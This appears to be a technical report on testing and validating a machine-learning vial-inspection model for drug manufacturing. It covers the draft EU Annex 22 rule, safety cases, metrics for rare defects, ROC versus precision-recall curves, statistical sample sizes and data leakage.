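Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. If the model misses neck cracks only in dim light on the smallest vials, the 40 combinations have a one in four chance of including that case, because defect, lighting and size can combine in 160 ways. Pairwise testing also comes from ordinary software, where a single run can expose a faulty rule. A learned model may catch most neck cracks in dim light but miss some, so one picture per combination is a very weak test.

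The severity and pairwise methods combine well. If the team keeps the 180 combinations for the three worst defects, 25 more are enough to pair each of the other five defects with every lighting state, size and supplier, for a total of 205.

Software can check how much of the range of operating conditions a collection of images covers. One measure, k-projection coverage, is based on combinations of k variables, so k = 2 gives pairwise coverage. Sahu and Carlan used a version from the Neural Network Dependability Kit, an open-source toolbox that can also suggest which images to add. They point out that people must filter these suggestions by how likely the conditions are and how easily the images can be obtained, as with "sunny with snow and a rainbow".

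Their own method chooses tests according to suspected defects in the model. In ordinary software, a tester who suspects that a program divides by zero enters a zero. On the vial line, an engineer might suspect that the model confuses the lamp's reflection with the edge of a crack, and collect images of cracked vials in which the reflection falls on that edge. If adding these images to the test lowers sensitivity, the engineer has found a weakness. The team then tests for another suspected defect, such as errors caused by image noise.

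Sahu and Carlan tried the method on a model that recognises stop signs, using a German collection of traffic-sign images, and on one that finds railway tracks, using 8,500 pictures taken from trains and trams. Both models did worse on the extended test sets than on the original ones. Sahu and Carlan take this as evidence that the new images exposed real weaknesses. They are probably right, but the result is weak support for the method, because engineers can keep new images on the grounds that the model does badly on them, which almost guarantees a worse score. A comparison with the same number of images chosen at random or by severity would be more informative. Because of this selection, a miss rate measured on such images is also a poor guide to the rate in production, and the team should report it separately.

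The stop-sign study also shows how available data can end up defining the operating conditions. It described them as all weather, lighting and sizes. Sahu and Carlan note that a real description would include the age and condition of the sign, but they had only the pictures in the collection. A drug maker with a large archive of old vial images faces the same temptation to fit the description to the data, so it should write the description before looking at the archive.

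Because no set of tests covers everything, Sahu and Carlan add a monitor that blocks the model's output when an input looks unfamiliar. This monitor is much like the novelty detector that the National Academies committee wants, and it has the same difficulties.

### The draft EU rule for drug manufacturing

Regulators may soon require drug makers in Europe to write such a description. Annex 22, a draft that PIC/S and the European Commission released in 2025, applies to models in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The vial model has a critical application, and the draft would allow it because the model is static and deterministic. The draft would bar large language models and other generative systems from critical applications. Manufacturers could use them for less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility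 for checking that the outputs were suitable.

Under the clause on intended use, the process expert is responsible for the description of purpose and inputs. Manufacturers should also identify limitations and possible erroneous or biased inputs. They must have this documentation available and review it even if an outside supplier trained the model. Under the clause on subgroups, the inputs can be divided by the decision (accept or reject), by site or equipment, by properties of the material or product, and by the type and severity of defects. Each of the four variables on the vial line falls into one of these categories.

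The draft leaves the choice of subgroups largely to the manufacturer. It calls for them "where applicable" and gives neither a number nor a method for selecting combinations. It also requires the test data to include enough cases from every subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. This gives manufacturers a reason to name few subgroups, such as only "accept" and "reject", because a company that names 480 must test all 480. The main protection against this is the process expert who approves the description, but that expert usually works for the same company.

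The intended-use section also allows a manufacturer to test the model less because a person makes the final decision. If it does, the description must include that person's responsibility, and the manufacturer must monitor the person's performance as it would any other manual process. Bhandari thinks monitoring the person is harder than testing the model, because most teams have much more practice in testing software than in showing that a reviewer is consistent. On the vial line, these requirements would apply to the inspector who looks through the reject bin if the team relied on that inspector to make up for less testing.

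None of this is in force. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, and in February 2026 EMA (2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*, a trade publisher's account of a conference that spring, lists the review of the comments as complete. By June the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on medicines data. Bhandari still describes the text as a draft in an article dated November 2026.

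The scope is most likely to change. Industry associations asked the agency to allow generative models even in critical applications, if there is a robust way to manage the risk. Brendan Cuddy chairs the agency's group of manufacturing inspectors. He told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters would consider classifying models by their impact on product quality and patient safety, and by how manufacturers can reduce the risks, instead of by whether their output is deterministic.

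EMA gathered evidence on this at an open workshop on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed it in a closed session the next day. EMA asked the experts, among other things, whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to such models regardless of the safeguards. *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (EMA, 2026) lists speakers from industry associations to present all six topics. These speakers know the factories well, but they also represent the companies that asked for looser rules, so the drafters should weigh their evidence with that in mind.

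Such a change would probably have little effect on the vial line. Its model is static and deterministic, and a missed crack has the same impact under either classification.

### Arguing that the model is safe

A manufacturer could produce every document in the draft without explaining why, together, they show that patients are safe. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and defence industries write this explanation as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned model. The table applies the six stages to the vial line and compares them with the draft annex.

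| AMLAS stage | On the vial line | Counterpart in the draft annex |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Say what the model does, where, and which hazards it could contribute to | Description of intended use |
| 2. Requirements | Turn "no defective vial reaches a patient" into measurable demands on the model | Metrics and acceptance criteria |
| 3. Data | Set requirements for the training, tuning and test images, and show that the images meet them | Detailed clauses on test data, no section on training data |
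| 4. Learning | Justify the choice of model and how the team trained it | Little beyond qualified staff working together |
| 5. Verification | Show that the model meets the demands on new images | Test plan and test execution |
| 6. Deployment | Show that it still meets them on the real line | Change control and monitoring |

The gap in the third row is well known. O'Connell reports that most comments on the annex asked for a section on training data and bias, and Cuddy said the drafters were considering how to respond. But the draft has the advantage of being short, and an inspector can check most of its clauses directly, whereas assessing a safety case means judging whether an argument is convincing.

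Paterson and colleagues insist that a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system, environment and set of hazards. Their worked example is a model that finds and reads road signs. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. The model may also read a stop sign correctly but place it wrongly. If the sign applies only to traffic leaving a motorway, the car may stop on the main carriageway and cause a crash. To find this hazard, the team has to ask how the car uses the model's output as well as list weather and lighting, so the description of operating conditions should cover the surrounding system as well as the images. For the vial model, this includes whether a leak test follows the camera, because a miss rate that is acceptable with the leak test may not be acceptable without it.

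The same dependence limits a safety case, whose argument holds only while its stated assumptions hold. An unstated assumption, such as that the glass never mists over, can undermine the argument without anyone noticing. Paterson and colleagues provide reusable argument patterns to save effort, but warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

They also expect teams to go back and forth between the stages. If verification shows that the model misses neck cracks in dim light, the team may tighten the requirements in stage 2, collect more such images in stage 3 and train again. Under the draft annex, the team would have to investigate and document the failed test. If the team changed the description of intended use, the process expert would have to approve the new version. Once the developers have used the test images to improve the model, they need new ones for the next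 test.

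## Setting pass marks when dangerous cases are rare

Before the next test, the team has to decide what result counts as a pass. The draft annex from PIC/S makes the process expert responsible for the pass marks, which can differ between subgroups but must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A factory that switches from human inspectors to a camera therefore has to find out how many defects the inspectors catch. The draft also suggests several metrics for an accept-or-reject model, including accuracy, precision and F1. All three can mislead on a line where only one vial in a thousand is defective.

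### Accuracy, precision and F1

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. On an average day, the vial model correctly classifies 98 defective vials and 98,901 good ones, so its accuracy is 99.0 percent. A rule that accepts every vial gets the 99,900 good ones right, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. With a pass mark of 99.5 percent accuracy, the team would reject the model and approve a rule that lets through 100 dangerous vials a day.

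This happens because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each class is. Sensitivity has a weight of 0.001 on the vial line, so a fall in sensitivity from 98 percent to zero would lower accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Precision, which medical texts call positive predictive value, is the share of rejected vials that are defective. For the model it is 98 out of 1,097, or 8.9 percent. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum. The result is always closer to the lower of the two.

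| Metric | Vial model | Rule that accepts everything | Depends on prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98% | 0% | No |
| Specificity | 99% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Precision | 8.9% | None, as it rejects nothing | Yes |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0 | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.5% | 50% | No |

F1 at least gives the useless rule a poor score, but it has other faults. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) judged 32 measures by two criteria: a model with correct probabilities should get the best expected result, and the measure should either leave out the consequences of errors or weigh them properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both. It also leaves out the good vials that the model correctly accepts, and its value depends on which class the team treats as the one of interest. If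 that class is "good" instead of "defective", the same four counts give an F1 of 0.995 instead of 0.16.

Balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids the weighting problem. But *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for spotting early tumours in the gullet, warns that this measure can make a model look more useful than it is. Even a low false alarm rate produces an unmanageable number of alarms when nearly every case is harmless. The vial model's score of 98.5 percent does not show that the model discards ten good vials for every defective one.

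The team is therefore better off setting separate pass marks for sensitivity and specificity. Precision is still useful for working out how many rejected vials an inspector would have to re-examine.

### Correcting results from an enriched test set

At natural prevalence, a test with 500 defective vials would need 500,000 vials. Teams usually avoid this by enriching the test set, which means including a higher proportion of defects than production has. Suppose the team tests 500 defective vials and 5,000 good ones, and the model catches 490 of the defective vials and wrongly rejects 50 of the good ones. Sensitivity and specificity are 98 and 99 percent, as before, but precision is now 490 out of 540, or 91 percent, and F1 is 0.94. These precision and F1 figures are correct for the test set but far too high for the production line.

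To correct the precision, the team combines the sensitivity and false alarm rate from the test with the prevalence on the line. The false alarm rate is the share of good vials that the model wrongly rejects, or 1 minus the specificity:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

For the vial line, the numerator is 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098. The denominator is 0.00098 + (0.01 × 0.999) = 0.01097, so the precision is again 8.9 percent. The team can recalculate F1 and accuracy in the same way.

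The formula also shows why precision is a poor pass mark. If a bad delivery of glass doubles the defects to 200 a day, precision almost doubles, to 16 percent, even though the model is the same and twice as many defective vials get through.

The correction works only if each class in the test has the same make-up as in production. Test sets often contain extra difficult cases among the good vials too. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 20 percent of good vials with air bubbles and 0.8 percent of the others. If 1 percent of good vials on the line have bubbles, the overall false alarm rate is about 1 percent. If half of the good vials in the test have bubbles, the measured rate is 10.4 percent. The team then has to measure the rate for each group separately and weight the two rates by the groups' shares in production before it uses the formula. It has to do the same for defective vials if the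 mix of defects in the test differs from that in production.

### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall curves

All of these metrics describe a model at one threshold. To compare models before choosing a threshold, developers often draw a curve covering every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen defective vial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, which is called recall in machine learning. Guessing gives an area under this curve equal to the prevalence, which is 0.001 on the vial line.

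Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead readers when the classes are imbalanced. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At one point on the curve, the classifier found 500 of the positives in both datasets, but raised 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. The ROC plots looked the same, but precision at that point fell from about 75 to about 25 percent.

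Researchers also tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. On one test set, with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, the program with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another program had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106, so the choice of curve changed which program scored higher.

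Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, accept the arithmetic but draw the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, the ROC area of a given classifier stayed the same whether there were 1, 9 or 99 negatives for every positive, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. They consider this a strength of the ROC curve, because adding negatives to the test set does not make a classifier worse. The curve also loses no information about precision, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the precision at each point with the formula above.

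Saito and Rehmsmeier also complained that two of their simulated classifiers had the same ROC area of 0.8, although one was much better among the highest-scoring cases. Richardson and colleagues reply that one can instead measure just the part of the area below a false alarm rate of, say, 10 percent. In their simulations, this partial area distinguished between two such classifiers and still did not depend on the class imbalance.

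McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. In the terms of the vial line, let t be the score of a defective vial, F(t) the share of good vials that score above t, and R(t) the share of all vials that score above t. Then, averaging over the defective vials:

- ROC area = 1 − average of F(t)
- precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of F(t) / R(t)

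The ROC area and the precision-recall area both penalise a defective vial for the good vials ranked above it. The precision-recall area also divides the penalty by R(t), which is small at high scores, so mistakes near the top of the ranking count for more. Suppose a cracked vial scores just below a good one, and a better model swaps them. The ROC area increases by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but the precision-recall area increases more when the pair is near the top.

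The precision-recall area's extra weight on high scores is misplaced for a factory worried about misses. The system already rejects a cracked vial that scores 0.9, while cracked vials with low scores reach patients. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the ROC area when misses are the more serious error. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are more serious and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists can test only a few promising molecules.

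They add that proviso because the precision-recall area favours groups with a higher prevalence. In one simulation, 5 percent of one group and 1 percent of another were positive, and repeatedly choosing the version with the best precision-recall area worsened the ranking within the lower-prevalence group. The effect was milder in real data, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. If one supplier's glass had five times as many defects as another's, a team that chose models this way might end up with one that ranked the better supplier's vials less accurately.

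McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the precision-recall area is better under class imbalance, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim.

The dispute continues, with *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calling the ROC area deceptive under severe imbalance. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both the ROC and precision-recall areas for tasks in which false alarms must stay below a set share of all detections, and instead maximizes sensitivity within that limit. The proposed precision-recall-gain curve rescales both axes to remove the dependence on prevalence. But *meval* (2025), which describes a software toolbox that includes this curve, notes that the area under it is often undefined for small samples with strong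 imbalance.

The critics of the ROC curve are right that a reader can easily overlook the number of false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the factory would throw away almost 10,000 good vials a day, so nine tenths of the width of the ROC plot covers settings that it would never use. But switching to the precision-recall area doesn't solve this. If the scores of good and defective vials followed two bell curves of equal width, the vial model would have a ROC area of 0.999 and a precision-recall area of about 0.87. The factory couldn't tell from either number that it will miss two defective vials a day and discard 999 good ones. The areas can help the factory choose between candidate models, but the pass marks should apply to the model's results at the threshold that the factory will use.

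### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

That threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of rejecting a good vial, and p the probability that a particular vial is defective. Accepting the vial costs p × M on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × F. Rejecting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a wasted vial costs $20. As before, one missed defect in a hundred injures a patient, and the company values avoiding an injury at $1 million, so a miss costs $10,000 on average. The system should then reject any vial whose probability of a defect is above 20/10,020, or about 0.2 percent. The common default threshold of 50 percent would make sense only if a miss cost no more than a wasted vial.

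Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10 percent, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians in different countries suggested thresholds from 5 to 40 percent, so even experts disagree about how to weigh the harm of unnecessary advanced surgery against that of missing a malignant tumour.

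In a test on 894 women, the model correctly identified 414 of 434 malignant tumours at the 10 percent threshold and raised 164 false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues summarise such results as net benefit. To calculate it, they count each false alarm as one ninth of a correct detection, subtract the total from the correct detections, and divide by the number of patients:

(414 − 164/9) / 894 = 0.44

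By the same formula, giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43, and giving it to none would have a net benefit of zero. The model does better than both policies, but only narrowly better than the first. This is not apparent from its accuracy of 79 percent.

On the vial line, the team could compare the cost of a few thresholds directly. The current setting appears below with two invented alternatives:

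| Threshold | Defects missed per day | Good vials rejected per day | Daily cost if a miss costs $10,000 | Daily cost if a miss costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 300 | $56,000 | $256,000 |
| Current | 2 | 999 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Lower | 1 | 1,998 | $50,000 | $90,000 |

Lowering the current threshold catches one more defective vial a day and wastes 999 more good ones. At $20 a vial, the waste costs $19,980, so the change is worthwhile if a miss costs $50,000 but not if it costs $10,000. The team has to make this comparison on tuning data, not on the test images.

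The formula for p also works only if the probabilities are correct for the production line, and an enriched set distorts them. In a set with ten good vials for every defective one, the odds of a defect are about 100 times higher than in production. If the model's scores are calibrated to that set, a probability of 0.2 percent on the line corresponds to a score of about 0.17. A team that applied a threshold of 0.002 to these scores would discard far too many good vials.

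Correcting a model's probabilities can make it look worse on some metrics. The tumour model underestimated the risk: there were 23 percent more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, most of the summary measures based on right and wrong classifications worsened markedly at the 10 percent threshold. They conclude that measures that can worsen when a model's probabilities improve are unsafe for judging it.

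If nobody can agree on how bad each kind of error is, the team can check how the model performs over a range of plausible thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version of the Brier score that covers only those thresholds. The ordinary Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The paper's review of work from three machine-learning conferences found that most papers evaluated models at a fixed threshold or on a fixed number of top-ranked cases.

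Some companies will not want to put a price on an injury, and a regulator may not accept the price. The team can then start from the number of misses it considers tolerable. If that is three a day and the line produces 100 defects a day, sensitivity must be at least 97 percent. With 200 defects a day, it would have to be at least 98.5 percent, so the pass mark is valid only up to a stated prevalence.

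Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimums for sensitivity because the threshold needed to reach one may imply an unreasonable trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. This is a good reason not to use a minimum to choose the threshold, but a minimum is still useful as a separate check, since the threshold with the lowest expected cost could leave patients with a risk that the company has no right to impose.

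### How many defective vials a claim needs

With 10 misses in 500 defective vials, the measured sensitivity is 98 percent, but the result is not strong enough to meet a pass mark of 97 percent at 95 percent confidence. A model with a true sensitivity of 96.6 percent would, by chance, miss 10 or fewer of the 500 about 5 percent of the time, so the test supports a sensitivity of at least about 96.6 percent. With 20 misses in 1,000 vials, the measured sensitivity would be the same, but the result would support at least about 97.1 percent, which is enough to pass.

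The arithmetic is simplest when the team allows no misses. A model with sensitivity s catches all of n defective vials with probability s multiplied by itself n times, provided that the misses are independent. To support 95 percent sensitivity, the team needs enough vials for this probability to fall to 5 percent or less when s is 0.95. It is 5.1 percent for 58 vials and 4.9 percent for 59, so the answer is 59. For 99 percent sensitivity, it is 299. The table gives the numbers for tests that allow some misses, again at 95 percent confidence:

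| Misses allowed | Defective vials to support 95% sensitivity | Defective vials to support 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

The confidence level describes the test procedure. A model with a true sensitivity of 95 percent or less would pass such a test at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that a passing model is good enough also depends on the quality of the models the team put forward, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

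Allowing no misses keeps the test small but fails many good models. A model that really catches 98 percent of defects has only a 30 percent chance of catching all 59. If the test uses 181 vials and allows four misses, that model's chance of passing rises to about 70 percent, while a model that catches 95 percent is as unlikely to pass as before.

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it tests 59 vials and can add 34 more after one miss, to reach the 93 in the next row, a model with a true sensitivity of 95 percent has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from just under 5 percent to about 7.5 percent. The team also can't count ten photographs of one cracked vial as ten vials, because a model that misses the crack in one photograph will probably miss it in the others.

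At natural prevalence, the team needs about 299,000 vials, or three days of output, to get 299 defective ones. Someone must then examine every vial with a more reliable method to find out which are defective. With an enriched set, the team needs only 299 known defects, but it must show that these resemble the defects on the line. Specificity is much easier to establish because good vials are plentiful. The 50 false alarms among 5,000 good vials already support an upper bound of about 1.3 percent on the false alarm rate.

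The draft annex requires "adequate statistical confidence" for each subgroup but does not define the term. Testing a separate set of 59 defective vials for each of the 480 combinations in the description of operating conditions would take 28,320 defective vials, more than the line produces in nine months.

The results would also be hard to interpret. If the model caught exactly 98 percent in every combination, it would still miss at least one vial in about 334 of the 480. If it caught only 95 percent, about 23 would pass by chance.

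A more realistic plan is to prove a minimum sensitivity for each of the eight defect types, which takes 472 defective vials if the team allows no misses. The team can use the combinations to look for weak spots, without claiming to have proved a sensitivity for each.

### Very low failure rates

To support a claim that the model misses at most one defective vial in N, a team needs to test it on about 3 × N defective vials without a miss. The vial line produces 36,500 defective vials a year, so showing that the model misses no more than one a year would take about 110,000 of them, or three years' worth.

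In aviation, the usual target for the most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting this by testing alone takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for a thousand running side by side. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the classic case against trying to do this. They also examined two apparent workarounds. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs still requires far too much testing. Combining several separately written programs helps only if they fail independently, and testing cannot establish independence at such low failure rates.

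The same difficulty affects the leak test that could back up the camera. To show that the leak test catches at least 95 percent of the cracked vials the model misses, the team needs 59 such vials. If the model misses 0.5 percent of cracked vials, finding those 59 takes about 11,800 cracked vials. Together, the two checks would then miss no more than about 0.025 percent of cracks. Proving that figure directly for the combined system takes about 12,000 cracked vials, so testing the two checks separately saves almost nothing. The team can save effort only by arguing from physics that a crack that is hard to see need not be hard to detect electrically. This argument is plausible for a crack hidden by a reflection, but weaker for a very fine one.

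For the reasons Khlaaf gives, the strict development methods that engineers rely on for conventional aircraft software help less with a learned model. Formal verification, proving mathematically that a program behaves correctly for every input in a given range, would avoid sampling. But the National Academies committee reports that the leading methods work on small benchmark collections and are orders of magnitude behind current models that interpret images. These methods also mostly cover small changes to the pixels. A proof that slight changes in brightness never alter the vial model's decision would not cover a new kind of crack.

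The remaining option is to claim only as much for the model as the test supports and to add safeguards around it. Sahu and Carlan suggest measuring the remaining risk by the inputs that get past their monitor for unfamiliar images and cause a failure. On the vial line, these would be defective vials that both the monitor and the model accept, and the factory has no easy way to count them.

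## Keeping the test data independent

The sample sizes in the previous section are valid only if there was no leakage. Leakage occurs when the model receives information during development, about the test data or the correct answer, that it would not have in use. It can hide overfitting, for example when the training and test images were taken through the same smeared lens.

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe how the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA audits machine learning models. The audits are based on a principle that the company and its academic partners set out in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). A developer has to define where the model may be used and how to draw random samples from that setting, set minimum performance levels according to the risk, and pass a statistical test on independent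 samples. Developers should not be able to inspect the test data. Several of the authors work for TÜV AUSTRIA or its joint venture, so they have an interest in presenting the audit as effective, but their list of mistakes from real audits is useful.

### How information leaks into a test

In the simplest form of leakage, the same person or object appears in both the training and the evaluation data. In 2017, researchers presented a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They first split their 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at random, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for evaluation. If a patient has four images, then for each one in the evaluation set there is a 99.2 percent chance that at least one of the others is in the training data. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the model memorised features of individual patients and did worse once the researchers accounted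 for this in the split. The vial line would have the same problem if the developers photographed each defective vial ten times and split the photographs at random, since a mark in the glass can identify a vial.

Near-duplicates are harder to spot. The TÜV AUSTRIA auditors found images from one video sequence in both the training and the test data. On the vial line, a bent guide rail might chip 60 vials in an hour, all in the same place. Images of these vials could end up in both sets even if the team keeps all images of each vial on one side of the split, and a search for identical files would miss them. The team needs the production records to see that the chips have a common cause.

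Preprocessing, the work that developers do on data before training, can also carry information between the training and test sets. Oversampling, a common step, adds copies of examples from the rare class to make the classes more equal in size. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, warn against doing this before the split. If a team copies each defective image until it appears ten times, then sends a random 20 percent of all images to the test set, the chance that a defective test image has no copy in the training data is about one in two million.

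Choosing which measurements to use is a less obvious example. Suppose an engineer takes 1,000 measurements from each of 100 images, half of them of defective vials, and every measurement is as meaningless as a coin toss. By chance, the best one will agree with the labels on about 66 images. If the engineer picks it before splitting the images, it will score about 66 percent on the test half but only 50 percent on new vials. The remedy is to split first, use only the training images to select measurements or calculate a brightness correction, and then apply the same correction to the test images.

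Sometimes an input reveals the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Schweighofer and colleagues give an invented example in which recordings of each bird species come from a different source with its own audio format, so the model can learn to tell the formats apart instead of the calls. The vial model could similarly learn to detect image quality if the archive stored rejected vials at a higher quality. One easy check is to blank out the vial in every image and train a model on what remains. If that model still does better than guessing, the background contains information about the outcome.

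A random split can also let a model use later data to predict earlier events. Suppose a worn mould leaves a line on the glass that gets deeper from January to June. With a random split of these images, the model trains on vials from June and is tested on vials from March, whose lines are shallower than some in its training data. In use, it will have to inspect vials from July, whose lines are deeper than any it was trained on.

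Kapoor and Narayanan also count unrepresentative test data as leakage. Their example is a study on diagnosing autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The vial line could easily have a similar problem. If the test set has 500 defective vials and the inspectors disagreed about 50 of them, the model might miss six of those 50 and four of the other 450. Removing the disputed vials because their labels are uncertain would then raise the measured sensitivity from 98 to 99.1 percent. This is not leakage in the usual sense, because no test information has reached the model, but it likewise overstates how well the model protects patients.

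### Splitting by vial, batch, site and time

To prevent most of these problems, developers keep related images together when they split the data. How they group the images determines which weaknesses the test can expose.

| Unit of the split | Weakness the test can expose | Weakness it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The model has memorised particular images | It has memorised particular vials |
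| Vial | It has memorised particular vials | It relies on marks common to one batch or one machine fault |
| Batch | It relies on marks common to one batch | It relies on the lamps or camera at one site |
| Site | It relies on the lamps or camera at one site | It fails at a site unlike those in the test |
| Time | It does worse on vials made after training | It fails after a change that comes later than the test |

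The way the team splits the data should match the claim it wants to make about the model. For a model that one factory will use next year, the team can train on batches made before a certain date and test on later ones, leaving out any batch that straddles the date. If the company wants to use the model at other factories, the team needs to split the data by site. With three factories, it can train on two and test on the third, repeating this until it has tested on each factory once. This tests the effect of changing sites only three times, however many vials each factory supplies, and a model can still fail at a fourth site even when the training and test data are properly separated.

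Grouping also shows that a test set can hold less information than its size suggests. If 500 defective vials come from 25 machine faults, 20 from each, the model will tend to catch or miss the vials from one fault together. A standard formula adjusts for this by dividing the number of vials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation between misses within a group. If r is 0.2, the 500 vials carry about as much information as 104 independent ones. Splitting the data by single vials would not avoid this loss and would make it easier to overlook.

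### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan searched the scientific literature and found 22 papers, from 17 fields, that report errors of this kind in their own fields. Together, these papers identified 294 affected studies. (Kapoor and Narayanan had counted 329 in their 2022 preprint.) Leakage occurred in all 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies.

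The totals do not give a rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not draw a sample from all of science. The share of affected papers varies widely between the reviews on their list, from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in law. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code. Papers in prestigious journals can also have leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered the leakage.

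Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Four papers claimed that complex learned models did far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models had no substantial advantage. None of the errors could be detected by reading the papers.

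Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions on which researchers must justify, for each type of leakage, why their results are free of it. An auditor of the vial model could use this form, though the answers are only as reliable as the people who fill it in. Unlike most scientists, a factory can also run the model alongside the existing inspection for a few weeks without using its output to make decisions. If sensitivity in this trial is well below the test result, leakage is one likely reason.

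### Testing many models on the same vials

A clean test set can lose its independence through repeated use, because when a team uses it to pick the best of several models, the chosen model's score is too optimistic, as it would be on tuning data. Suppose a team tests twenty models, each with a true sensitivity of 98 percent, on the same 500 defective vials. Each model misses ten vials on average, but if their errors are independent, the best-scoring model misses between four and five on average, which gives it a measured sensitivity of about 99.1 percent.

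Testing many models has a more serious effect on the pass mark. A test on 500 defective vials can support a claim of more than 98 percent sensitivity, at 95 percent confidence, if the model misses no more than four. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 98 percent has a 2.8 percent chance of passing. If twenty such models are tested, the chance that at least one passes is about 43 percent.

As with tuning data, the effect is smaller when the models tend to miss the same vials. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this similarity as a reason why reuse does less harm. But developers also learn from each result. If they see that seven of the ten missed vials have cracks in the neck and collect more pictures of neck cracks, the next model may miss only four. Part of the improvement is probably real and part is specific to those 500 vials, but another test on the same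 vials can't separate the two.

### Evidence from public competitions

Reusing test data has done less damage in public competitions than one might expect from this arithmetic. The company Kaggle hosts contests in which teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public ranking, while a separate test set, used only once, decides the winner. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final results of over one hundred of these contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The evidence from ImageNet, which researchers have reused for years, is similar. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of ImageNet models stayed very consistent on new images.

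Knowing that the models keep their ranking is not enough for the vial line, however, because the drug maker has to know how many defects the model will miss. Schweighofer and colleagues cite the same ImageNet study for its finding that the models performed worse on the new images. They attribute the drop to a shift in the data, so it need not be a sign of overfitting to the test set.

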